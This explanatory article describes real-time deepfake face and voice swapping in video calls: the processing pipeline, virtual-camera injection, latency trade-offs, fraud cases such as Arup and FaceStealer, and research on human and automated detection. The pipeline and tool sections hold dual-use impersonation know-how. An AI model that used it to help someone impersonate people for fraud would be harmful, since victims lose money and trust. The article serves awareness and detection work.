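# Real-time deepfake face and voice swapping in live video calls

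## How does software replace a face and a voice during a live call?

A deepfake is video, image or sound that someone has made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. In a live swap, software produces the deepfake during the call. A real person, the driver, talks in front of a webcam. The other side sees and hears the driver's words, expressions and head movements, but with the face and voice of someone else, the target. A recorded fake, by contrast, is a clip that someone made or stole before the call and plays into it.

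A live swap and a recorded fake can look alike on screen until someone asks a question. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, note that a fake rendered in advance cannot respond to an arbitrary instruction, whereas a live swap reproduces the response of the person controlling it. Frankovits and Mirsky (2023), in *Discussion Paper*, imagine a power plant technician who gets a call from an apparent manager urgently requesting a configuration change. If the technician has doubts and asks why, the attacker can answer in the manager's voice and adjust the story to the objection. Frankovits and Mirsky argue that people mistake familiarity for authenticity, and each sensible answer makes the caller seem more familiar. An attacker playing a recording has to keep the victim from asking questions, as in the 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup, which used a recording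 according to the Hong Kong government.

A live swap also has to be quick. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) counts a voice system as real-time only if the delay between the driver's microphone and the loudspeaker is at most one second, because a longer delay may make the victim suspicious. Most of the engineering described below aims to keep the delay under a similar limit.

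### One frame, from the webcam to the call

A small neural network finds the face in a frame of the driver's video and marks landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points line up with standard positions, and crops it around the face. It saves the transformation so that it can reverse it later.

The target enters as an identity embedding, a list of numbers that represents whose face it is. Face recognition supplies the method: a network trained on a great many photographs turns each face into such a list, and two photographs of one person yield lists that point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

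cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two lists point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated faces. The target's photograph does not change during the call, so the software can compute its embedding once, beforehand, and use it for every frame.

A network called the generator then combines the driver's aligned face with the target's embedding to produce a new face with the target's identity and the driver's expression, gaze and head angle. Training a generator is difficult because nobody has footage of two people making exactly the same movements in the same light. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an existing tool to put a stranger's face on real video of a person, then training a new system, StreamingSwap, to restore the original. The correct output is therefore always real footage.

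A system trained only on reconstruction error is barely penalised for leaving the identity unchanged, because a face swap alters very little of the picture. Luo and colleagues made sets of swaps whose identity similarity differed by more than 0.75 and found that the average reconstruction error differed by less than 0.05. A mild blur that left the person recognisable produced an error of about 0.15. They therefore added a separate identity penalty, 1 − cos(embedding of the generated face, embedding of the reference photograph). Without it, identity similarity fell from 0.573 to 0.241.

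The new face now has to go back into the frame. The software reverses the alignment and mixes the generated picture with the original under a mask:

output = m × generated + (1 − m) × original.

The value of m is 1 in the middle of the face and falls smoothly to 0 towards the edge, so there is no hard seam. The driver's original picture remains wherever m is 0, which is usually the hair, ears, neck, shoulders and background.

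The last step is to feed the altered video into the call. A calling program takes its picture from any camera the operating system lists, and a virtual camera is software that adds itself to that list and supplies a processed stream. According to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), a study of face-swapping and camera tools, programs such as Zoom and Teams treat a virtual camera driver as a physical device. Security specialists call this an injection attack, in which false video enters the software in place of the camera's own picture. In a presentation attack, the camera works normally but films something deceptive, such as a mask or a screen. The international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, does not cover injection through a virtual camera, as Firc and colleagues note, so passing it is no evidence that a defence works against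 injected video.

Injected video may have been prepared in advance rather than swapped live. Of the eight camera injection tools in the World Economic Forum's survey, three could carry both live and recorded video, and another three could carry only material prepared in advance.

### A trained model or a single photograph

The first face-swap programs had to be trained separately for each pair of people. They used a shared encoder, which compressed any face into a description of its expression, angle and lighting, and a separate decoder for each person, which rebuilt that person's face from the description. The program encoded the face of the driver, the person on camera, and decoded it with the target's decoder, so the target appeared to make the driver's expression.

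DeepFaceLive takes this approach. A companion program, DeepFaceLab, trains a model for a particular identity, and DeepFaceLive applies the trained model to a webcam stream. According to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*, a trade-press report from August 2024, the chief scientist of the detection company ID R&D needed two days of training to get a fully realistic face. Hobbyists share trained models of public figures, so it is mainly people who want to imitate a private person who need to train their own.

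FaceFusion and Deep-Live-Cam can swap in a person's face from one photograph, without training a new model for that person. Both can use InSwapper, a generator already trained on many people's faces, which takes the target's identity from an embedding of the photograph. Luo and colleagues note that InSwapper's makers have not published its architecture or training procedure, so how it generates the new face is partly unknown. The result is presumably less accurate for features the photograph doesn't show. A frontal portrait contains no information about the target's profile or teeth, so the network has to fill these in from what it has learned about other people.

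Deep-Live-Cam popularized the one-photograph method. Its repository on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, dates from 24 September 2023. In August 2024, clips of a user with the faces of George Clooney, J.D. Vance and Mark Zuckerberg spread on social media, and the project briefly topped GitHub's trending list. Biometric Update, drawing on Ars Technica, reported that the program combined existing packages under a new interface, using InSwapper to swap the face and GFPGAN, a restoration model, to sharpen the result. The program was new in letting an ordinary user run these pieces together, though it contained no scientific advance.

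The developers foresaw misuse. The project's README, as copied in late 2024 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, describes a built-in check that blocks nudity, graphic content and sensitive material such as war footage. The developers ask users to get consent from any real person whose face they use and to label the output as a deepfake. They also say they may shut the project down or add watermarks if the law requires it. Little of this addresses fraud, because an impostor's business call would contain nothing the check blocks, and the impostor can ignore the requests for consent and labelling.

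Ecosyste.ms counted 39,728 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) for the project in November 2024 and 98,186 two years later. By then, other users had also made 14,329 copies of the repository to work on the code. The software is still maintained. It was last updated on 8 November 2026, and 32 people contributed 138 changes in the preceding year. Stars measure curiosity more than use, and they don't measure how many people use the program against a victim.

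World Economic Forum researchers collected 17 widely discussed face-swapping tools between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five offered real-time swapping, and three of those could send their video to a virtual camera or an equivalent. The researchers relied on the tools' documentation and did not run them, so these counts could be too high or too low. None of the 17 had voice cloning built in.

### Changing the voice

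The voice therefore usually comes from a separate program. Text-to-speech cloning reads typed sentences aloud in the target's voice. This suits recorded messages, but in a conversation the typing causes delays, and the software has to invent the rhythm and emphasis. Voice conversion starts from the driver's own speech and changes only whose voice it sounds like, so hesitations and interruptions come when the driver makes them. Yasur and colleagues include accent and enunciation, along with the words, among the things voice conversion carries over, so a driver with the wrong accent will generally keep it.

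*MeanVC* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical streaming system. A speech recognition network processes the driver's speech in short blocks. It outputs its internal features rather than text, and these describe the sounds spoken but contain comparatively little about the speaker. A second network computes an embedding of the target's voice from a sample. A generator combines the speech features with this embedding to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. Finally, a network called a vocoder converts the spectrogram into audible speech.

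The hard part of swapping a voice is separating the words from the speaker. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero-VC* that compressing speech into a narrow enough code removes the speaker's timbre, but also much of the sentence's melody. Many systems then measure the speaker's pitch separately and put it back in. To measure pitch stably, they need a little of the sound that follows, and the wait for it is called look-ahead.

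Li and colleagues trained their system to work on 20 ms of sound at a time, with no look-ahead. They first run the training speech through an anonymiser, software that disguises the speaker while keeping words, rhythm and intonation largely intact. Their network learns to add a chosen voice to the disguised speech, and they discard the anonymiser after training. Giving the system up to 80 ms of future sound improved its scores by less than 3%. A version trained without the anonymiser improved by more than 12 to 15% and needed at least 40 to 60 ms of future sound before its scores levelled off.

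Li and colleagues say their system needs a "brief reference utterance" of the target's speech. They used two-second reference segments in training but state no minimum length. Three years earlier, Yasur and colleagues had already described methods that worked from a few seconds of speech, but an impostor who wanted the best quality typically had to collect 20 to 30 minutes and train a model on it. Extra recordings still help, though perhaps not by much. When Ma and colleagues tuned their system on utterances from known speakers, voice similarity on clean recordings rose only from 0.681 to 0.696.

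### Keeping time

Face-swapping software can keep up with the camera's frame rate and still delay the picture. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 ms. Suppose the software takes 8 ms to find and align the face, 25 ms to generate the new one, 7 ms to blend it in and 5 ms to output the frame, for a total of 45 ms. If it finishes each frame before starting the next, it can process only about 22 frames a second (1000 / 45) and has to drop the rest. If the stages run in parallel, so that one frame is being generated while the next is being aligned, only the slowest stage limits the rate. That stage takes 25 ms, so the software keeps up with the camera. Each frame still takes 45 ms to pass through, so the picture stays 45 ms late throughout the call.

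Measurements by Luo and colleagues show how far real methods differ on both counts. They ran all of them on the same consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090:

| Method | Frames per second | Delay (seconds) | Identity similarity (higher is better) | Lighting error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 28.6 | 0.05 | 0.735 | 0.252 |
| BlendFace | 16.5 | 0.28 | 0.533 | 0.301 |
| StreamingSwap | 21.2 | 1.78 | 0.577 | 0.242 |
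| DreamID-V | 1.8 | 44.9 | 0.734 | 0.509 |

InSwapper and BlendFace process each frame separately and generate the face in a single pass. DreamID-V and StreamingSwap are diffusion-type methods that process several consecutive frames together, starting from random noise and removing it over several steps. StreamingSwap gains most of its speed by processing only the region around the face and using only four steps.

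Its delay of 1.78 seconds is still longer than the one second that Yasur and colleagues allow. That figure covers only computation, so a live feed would add the time needed to gather each batch of frames. In one test, smaller batches cut the delay to 0.35 seconds but also lowered the rate to 11.4 frames a second. The older frame-by-frame method remains better suited to conversation, which can't run a few seconds late as a broadcast can.

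Changing the voice adds its own delay. The first instant of sound in a block must wait for the rest of the block, then for any look-ahead, then for the computation. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 298 ms: a 120 ms block, 20 ms of overlap to smooth the join with the next block, 100 ms of look-ahead and 58 ms of computation on a graphics card. MeanVC takes 211.5 ms, made up of a 160 ms block and 51.5 ms of computation on a single processor core. Zero-VC's 20 ms figure excludes computation, which on a server processor takes about 6% of the length of the sound. If that ratio holds for single blocks, computation adds little more than a millisecond.

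Shorter blocks can make the speech less intelligible. When Ma and colleagues halved their blocks to 80 ms, the share of characters that a speech recogniser got wrong when transcribing the output rose from 5% to 10%.

Pairing the illustrative 45 ms picture with X-VC's 298 ms voice makes the lips move 253 ms, or nearly eight frames, before the words arrive. Syncing them means delaying the picture by that amount, so the whole call lags by about 0.3 seconds before any network delay. With StreamingSwap, the face is slower than the voice, so the voice has to be delayed instead. The two can also drift out of sync during the call if one program slows down under load, so the World Economic Forum's researchers list drift between lips and sound among the signs that a verification service should measure.

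### Where the picture breaks

Most visible errors come from one of the steps above, and side views are the classic example. Landmarks disappear as the head turns, which makes alignment unreliable, and the generator was trained on fewer profiles than frontal faces. In 2023, Yasur and colleagues found that DeepFaceLive and similar models handled frontal poses very well but failed outside the range of their training. In 2026, Firc and colleagues still listed identity drift at extreme angles among the remaining faults, along with flicker and errors at the edge of the mask. StreamingSwap's error in matching the driver's head angle is about 12% smaller than InSwapper's, but that figure is an average over film-like footage, not a test of full profiles.

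Flicker occurs when a method processes each frame separately, because nothing keeps one frame consistent with the next. StreamingSwap uses the last few frames of its own output to guide the next ones, and Luo and colleagues report stable results over videos of up to ten minutes.

When a hand or a cup crosses the face, the software may paint the new face over it. FaceFusion has an optional occlusion mask that cuts foreground objects out of the swapped region, in effect setting m to 0 wherever the hand is. Firc and colleagues' results with hand gestures are consistent with the mask working, although they ran no comparison with it switched off. *Preserving Source Video Realism* (2025), which introduced LivingSwap, also reports more stable swaps when objects cover part of the face, and more accurate lighting. LivingSwap needs roughly a minute of computing for each second of video, so for now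 it is practical only for recorded fakes.

Changing light is difficult because the generated face has to match a scene that isn't in the target's photograph. The World Economic Forum's researchers found that only two of the 17 tools had improved blending or adjustments for poor light, and both worked mainly on still or recorded material and needed manual tuning. The common failures were mismatched skin tone, inconsistent shadows and visible seams, which video compression made worse. StreamingSwap, the newest live method, is only a modest improvement, with a lighting error about 4% lower than InSwapper's.

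Face-swapping software has improved least at matching head shape. It replaces only the face, so a target with a narrow face looks wrong on a driver with a broad neck, however good the generator is. Biometric Update noticed problems with neck size in the Deep-Live-Cam clips of August 2024. Two years later, StreamingSwap still generates only an enlarged region around the face and blends it into the driver's footage, leaving the driver's neck and build unchanged.

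## Which frauds have used fake video calls, and were the fakes live?

Fraudsters have used live swaps, but the clearest evidence comes from romance scams, where the victim expects a long, unscripted conversation. In the large thefts from companies, investigators have mostly described recordings or have published too little to tell. News reports often use "deepfake video call" for both live swaps and recordings. Victims usually can't tell which they saw, so the reliability of a claim that a fake was live depends on the evidence held by the person making the claim.

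### Payments by companies

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a phishing email from someone posing as the firm's UK-based chief financial officer. The email invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*). On the call he saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues, but Baron Chan, a senior police officer, told reporters that everyone except the victim was an impersonation (Hong Kong Free Press, February 2024).

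The employee sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in the UK. Prakash writes that the company began its inquiries a week after the first contact. Police had arrested nobody by early February and were still investigating in June.

The fullest official account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. Police believed the fraudsters had made the conference beforehand from public video clips and recordings of the executive's voice. Because it was a recording, the reply states, "there was actually no interaction" between the employee and the fraudster. The fake executive gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by text message. Chan had already told reporters in February that the videos involved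 no dialogue. In The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, the employee similarly recalls that the "CFO" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then ended it in a hurry.

Many later accounts describe a conversation anyway. The World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’*, an interview with Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, describes the employee as "talking" to deepfakes. Greig himself does not say that the call was live. He says he later tried to make a real-time deepfake of himself, which took about 45 minutes with open-source software and wasn't very convincing. He was testing what an amateur could do, not describing the fraud. The police account deserves more weight because the police investigated the case and the victim's memory of the meeting agrees with their account.

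In May 2024 an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong sent nearly HK$4 million to fraudsters. Someone posing as the chief financial officer of the UK head office contacted the employee on WhatsApp, then held a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes. According to the Hong Kong Government, police believed that the suspect had altered public videos and "played the altered content" during the meeting. This suggests a recording, but less definitely than the Arup account does, because it doesn't rule out interaction. It would also be hard to keep an employee from asking questions for half an hour.

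Police in Singapore recovered the money in a similar case. In March 2025 the finance director of a multinational received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer. The Singapore Police Force (2025) describe a video conference about a supposed restructuring and a call from a purported lawyer who stressed confidentiality. The director sent more than US$499,000. Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake* (2025) recounts that he became suspicious the next day, when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, and alerted his bank. Most of the money had by then reached accounts in Hong Kong, where police traced and withheld it.

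The Singapore police called this a scam "involving digital manipulation", which does not specify whether the fake was live. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, cites the case in an article on real-time fakes but gives no evidence that this one was live. The article also wrongly identifies the victim as the company's chief financial officer, whom the fraudster impersonated.

In May 2026, the Singapore Police Force (2026) made public a case in which scammers impersonated Prime Minister Lawrence Wong on a video call. The victim first received a WhatsApp message, with the profile photo of the Secretary to the Cabinet, telling him to attend a meeting with Wong. An email in the secretary's name asked for urgent funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz and came with a letter of guarantee that promised repayment within 15 business days. The letter was forged and carried the prime minister's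 signature. The victim signed a non-disclosure agreement and then joined a Zoom call with what looked like the prime minister, the president, a cabinet minister and foreign dignitaries. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) reports that the false prime minister closed the meeting by thanking the victim for attending, and a false lawyer took over. The victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million).

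The Singapore Police Force later obtained footage of the meeting and wrote in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) that the fraudsters had used deepfake technology to "fabricate images and videos" of the officials. That could describe a recording or a live swap, and the fraudsters could easily have recorded the prime minister's thanks in advance. In May 2026 the financial news site Caproasia reported charges against three people over SIM cards, but these relate to earlier cases of the same kind.

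In both Singapore cases, a fake lawyer helped persuade the victims. They had presumably never met this lawyer, so the impostor could answer questions without a deepfake. The Arup fraudsters dealt with questions by moving to text messages. A fraudster can apparently get much of the benefit of a live swap by showing a familiar face for a few minutes and handling questions some other way.

FaceStealer, the most lucrative scheme, mostly uses real webcam footage instead of deepfakes. *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), an FBI alert issued on 12 November, attributes more than $400 million in cryptocurrency thefts over 18 months to North Korean state hackers. The hackers take over a victim's messaging account and invite the victim's contacts to a video meeting. The link leads to a copy of Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet that the hackers control,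 where they play a clip of the account's owner, secretly recorded while that person was waiting for an earlier call to begin.

The clip can't respond to what the target says, so the hackers fake a technical fault. Posing as the familiar contact, they write in the meeting's chat that others can't hear the target, and offer a fix that installs malicious software. The software gives them access to the target's cryptocurrency, accounts and contacts. The fake meeting site also films the target, and the hackers can use that clip to deceive the next person. In several cases they waited months, or more than a year, for a victim's balance to grow before stealing it. They have also targeted open-source software maintainers, and earlier in 2026 they nearly succeeded in using a major JavaScript library to reach the many people who depend on it.

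*The 6 stages of FaceStealer* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the FBI has seized more than 900 of the clips, along with computer infrastructure used in the scheme. According to the FBI, the hackers still rely "overwhelmingly" on genuine footage and have only begun to make deepfakes, mainly of well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry, although The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) has "deepfake video calls" in its headline. A deepfake detector would find nothing synthetic in a genuine clip, and a detector built into the real Zoom or Teams could not check the call, because the hackers run the meeting site themselves.

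### Romance and investment scams

A recording is much less useful in a romance scam, because the scammer has to keep up a conversation, often over weeks, and the victim may ask for a video call to check that the other person is real.

The Yahoo Boys are loosely organised online scammers, many of them in Nigeria. In April 2024, WIRED reported on videos that showed them making live face-swapped calls. According to a summary by 9to5Mac, one of the two methods in the videos used two phones and a face-swapping app. In a typical story, the scammer claimed to have been robbed abroad and to need money for a hotel bill.

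404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes footage of a similar call from both ends. An elderly woman on Skype laughs at compliments from a white man with a greying beard. Footage from the scammer's side shows a young Black man at a laptop, using software that gives him the older man's face. This is strong evidence of a live swap, because the scammer, the swapped face and the victim's reactions are all visible together. How much money she lost, if any, is unknown. The footage came from a channel where fraudsters share material, so it may show an unusually successful call.

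Organised groups have also used this method. In October 2024 Hong Kong police announced 27 arrests over a romance and investment scam based in Hung Hom, Kowloon, with losses of more than HK$360 million. Police said the group used deepfakes to appear as attractive women when victims asked for video calls. This suggests the swaps were live, because a victim who asks for a call usually wants to talk.

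Scammers can also buy the software with support. The makers of Haotian AI, a live face-swapping program, market it to scammers. In May 2026, 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* described a test of the program on a Microsoft Teams call. The reporter had sent the company selfies and received a custom model of his face the same day. Chongluadao, a Vietnamese anti-scam nonprofit, published a translation of the article, *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), which gives the results in detail.

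In the first attempt, the reporter's face looked stretched and badly placed on the driver, who had a different build and was sitting in a dim hotel room. A driver with a more similar face got a much better result, even from a café on public Wi-Fi. The reporter joined the call and saw himself raise an eyebrow, smile and wave. At the reporter's request, the driver pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin without breaking the swap. But the picture warped when the driver spread his fingers in front of his face, and his eyes bulged when he brought his fingers close to them.

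Tom Cross, head of threat research at the security company GetReal, examined the files of Haotian AI's program and found InSwapper, the generator that FaceFusion and Deep-Live-Cam can also use. New technology therefore seems to explain little of the program's appeal. Haotian AI's technicians install it for customers and help them use it, so scammers don't need to understand the open-source tools.

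Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that more than $4 million had reached Haotian AI's wallets since October 2023. This shows that Haotian AI has paying customers, but not how much they stole. Its staff sent the reporter a picture of a video call with the logo of the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington DC. The department told 404 Media that it had received no reports of scammers using deepfakes. But it had warned the public in November 2025 about people impersonating its officials on video calls.

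Some scam operations hire people to appear on camera. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) summarises a March 2026 WIRED investigation into recruitment for scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. The job advertisements describe around a hundred live video calls a day. Over a twelve-hour shift, that would leave about seven minutes per call, so other workers presumably do most of the courtship by text.

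People hired as "AI models" may not always use AI. Bitdefender, summarising the same investigation, reports that the workers sometimes use deepfakes to look like someone else. Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* describes models who offer scammers video calls, identity verification and meetings in person, for which they need to show their real faces. On such a call, the face and voice can be real while the person lies about who they are and what they want.

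### Job interviews

An applicant has to answer questions, so a fake job interview needs either a live swap or a real person willing to take part. In June 2022 the FBI warned of complaints about applicants for remote jobs whose lip movements did not match their speech. Sometimes a cough or sneeze did not match the picture either. The bureau suspected voice deepfakes in some of these interviews. A helper speaking off camera or a poor connection could cause similar mismatches.

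More recent warnings concern North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) reports that some of these workers have also stolen their employers' data and demanded payment. The notice lists face-swapping during video interviews among their methods but does not include how often it happens.

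Other methods need no live swap. The FBI (2025) describes people in the United States who help the workers get hired and give employers an American address for company devices, sometimes without understanding the scheme. A stand-in can also show their own face in the interview while someone else does the job. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews. The application photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, and the person on camera matched it. The altered photograph alone could explain the match, so the case isn't evidence of a live swap.

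In early 2025, Dawid Moczadło, co-founder of the small software security company Vidoc Security, suspected that an applicant's face was a deepfake and asked the applicant to put a hand in front of it. The applicant refused, and Moczadło ended the interview. The refusal and the odd-looking picture make a live swap likely, though nobody saw the applicant's real face.

In 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how hard this would be. A researcher with no experience of image manipulation, using a five-year-old computer, took 70 minutes to create a false identity for live video interviews. The result makes the FBI's warnings more plausible, but it doesn't show how many job applicants have tried such a deception.

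### How common are live swaps?

Nobody has a reliable count of frauds that used fake video calls. The FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These figures cover every use of AI, including written messages and fake photographs, so we can't use them to estimate how many frauds involved video calls, let alone live swaps.

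Hong Kong police have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023. They had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024, including the Arup fraud. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) lists no cases for January to May 2026, a period with 11,565 technology crimes. Deepfake fraud may be rare there, or victims may not recognise it. Even so, the city's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*, was a HK$145 million theft in which scammers used deepfake technology to pose as the victim's acquaintance. It is unclear whether they made a video call.

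Police usually classify crimes by offence, not by the software used. The Hong Kong Government gives this reason for having no figures on the use of AI in 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026. Police would also struggle to identify live swaps, because victims rarely record their calls and someone fooled by a genuine FaceStealer clip might well report a deepfake. To show from a recording that a swap was live, investigators have to find a moment when the false face responded to something that no one could have scripted.

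| Case | Loss | Outcome | Was the fake live? | On whose word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | About HK$200 million | Police still investigating in June 2024 | No, recorded | Hong Kong Government |
| Trading company, Hong Kong, 2024 | Nearly HK$4 million | Police still investigating in June 2024 | Probably recorded | Hong Kong Government |
| Multinational, Singapore, 2025 | Over US$499,000 | Police recovered the money | Unknown | Singapore Police Force mention only "digital manipulation" |
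| Acquaintance of victim, Hong Kong, 2025 | HK$145 million | Unknown | Unknown, as is whether there was a video call | The Standard |
| False prime minister, Singapore, 2026 | US$3.8 million | Police obtained footage of the call | Unknown | Singapore Police Force mention fabricated "images and videos" |
| FaceStealer, 2025–2026 | Over $400 million | FBI seized clips and infrastructure | No, mostly genuine recordings | FBI |
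| Yahoo Boys, 2024 | No reliable total | Unknown | Yes | WIRED, in 9to5Mac's summary |
| Romance call on Skype | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | 404 Media, from footage of both sides |
| Hung Hom, Hong Kong, 2024 | Over HK$360 million | 27 arrests | Probably | Hong Kong police |
| Hired "AI models", 2026 | No reliable total | Unknown | Live callers, some with swapped faces | WIRED, in Bitdefender's summary |
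| Vidoc Security applicant, 2025 | None | Interviewer ended the call | Probably | Vidoc's co-founder |

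## Can people or software recognise a live swap by watching and listening?

People recognise recorded face swaps more often than chance, but in most experiments they misjudge between a fifth and a third of the clips. Detection software does very well on fakes that resemble its training examples, but often does little better than guessing on others. Researchers have mostly tested people and software on recordings, so there is little direct evidence of how well either can recognise a swap during a live call.

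### What people notice

The fakes most like a live swap come from *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026). The researchers paid 100 people to film themselves at home, talking to the camera or drinking from a mug, then swapped the faces with FaceFusion, a program that also works live. Another 100 people each watched 60 clips of up to about half a minute, drawn from a pool that was half fake, and judged 78% correctly. A third group of 100 judged 74% of clips correctly from a standard research collection based on YouTube videos.

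Other results vary widely. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed 70 ten-second clips to 1,901 students, who were right about two-thirds of the time, according to the University of Florida (2026). Accuracy was 76% in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), where participants were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos but misjudged the deepfakes more often. It was 81% in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), which tested only 24 people. In a survey reported by SecurityBrief UK, 41% of British adults identified face swaps. Much of the variation probably comes from the choice of clips. In an earlier experiment that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite, people caught 71% of easy fakes but 25% of very difficult ones.

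Cloned voices are at least as hard to recognise. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked 300 listeners whether single clips were real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Another 304 people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said it was the same person about 80% of the time.

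Listeners have also become more suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players recognised 71% of fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but they recognised only 64% of real voices, down from 73%. Warning people about deepfakes may therefore make them doubt genuine callers without helping them catch more impostors.

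All these participants judged recordings, and those looking for fakes knew that some were present. An employee on a call with the finance director has no such warning. But a call gives the employee more evidence than a short clip, and Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips more accurately. The employee may also know the person being impersonated. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well, which should help more with a spouse or close colleague than with an executive the employee has met twice.

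The evidence on voices also has a gap, because Barrington and colleagues tested voice clones generated from transcripts, whereas live voice conversion keeps the live speaker's timing. A listener who has learned to notice stilted rhythm may therefore hear nothing wrong in a live swap.

The common tip to watch for odd blinking or blurred edges is unreliable for live swaps. A driver who blinks normally produces a fake that blinks normally. Blurred edges can reveal a swap, but compression and background filters blur genuine callers too. Postiglione and colleagues checked whether 20 features of a video predicted how well people judged it, and found that neither blur nor the average openness of the eyes did. They didn't measure blinks or tell anyone to look for them, so their study doesn't test the advice directly. In the British survey, which is a closer test, people who relied on strange skin,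 movement, hair, teeth or eyes did only slightly better than others.

The size of the face mattered more. In the YouTube collection, accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest, so a caller who fills the frame is probably easier to judge than one sitting far back. Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the answer after each clip, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, then levelled off after about twenty rounds. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Spotting fakes* that improving people's detection of deepfakes has proved difficult.

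### What detectors measure

Passive detection means judging a call from its picture and sound, without asking the caller to do anything. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) distinguishes detectors that look for errors in the pixels from those that measure something about the person, such as eye movements or pulse.

To detect pixel errors, developers usually train a neural network on many real and fake videos and let it find the differences. One likely difference is an abrupt change in sharpness or noise at the blending edge around the swapped face. Another is flicker, which a detector can pick up by comparing neighbouring frames for changes in skin texture or outline that head movement doesn't explain. The network typically gives each frame a score, and the software combines these into one score for the video.

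Lip-sync detectors compare the mouth with the sound. The lips have to close for a "p" or "b", for example, so an open mouth during either sound is suspicious. Pulse detectors look for the slight change in skin colour that each heartbeat causes by changing the amount of blood in the skin. They average the colour of a patch of cheek or forehead in every frame and check for a regular rhythm at a plausible heart rate. Generated skin may lack this rhythm or have different rhythms in different places. According to Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, methods based on facial movements and biological signals have achieved 50% to 96% accuracy, and they need sharp, high-resolution video.

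Speech detectors check for unusual patterns in the spectrum, unnatural intonation and traces of particular generators. *Hydaway introduces real-time enterprise audio deepfake detection* (Jadhav, 2026) describes one commercial product that does this. In a live swap, the intonation comes largely from a real speaker, so the spectrum is probably more useful for detection.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine sample:

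AUC = P(score of a fake > score of a genuine sample).

Suppose a detector gives two fakes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine videos scores of 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a fake with a genuine video, and the fake has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.0. AUC measures only how well the detector ranks videos. To issue warnings, someone must also choose the score above which the software raises an alarm, and a threshold that works on laboratory videos may flag many genuine calls.

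### Unfamiliar fakes and compressed video

A detector can learn the habits of the programs that made its training examples instead of something common to all fakes. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested for this with 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly manipulated during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Open-source detectors that had scored close to 1.0 on older test data did far worse:

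| Detector | Material | AUC on original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 |
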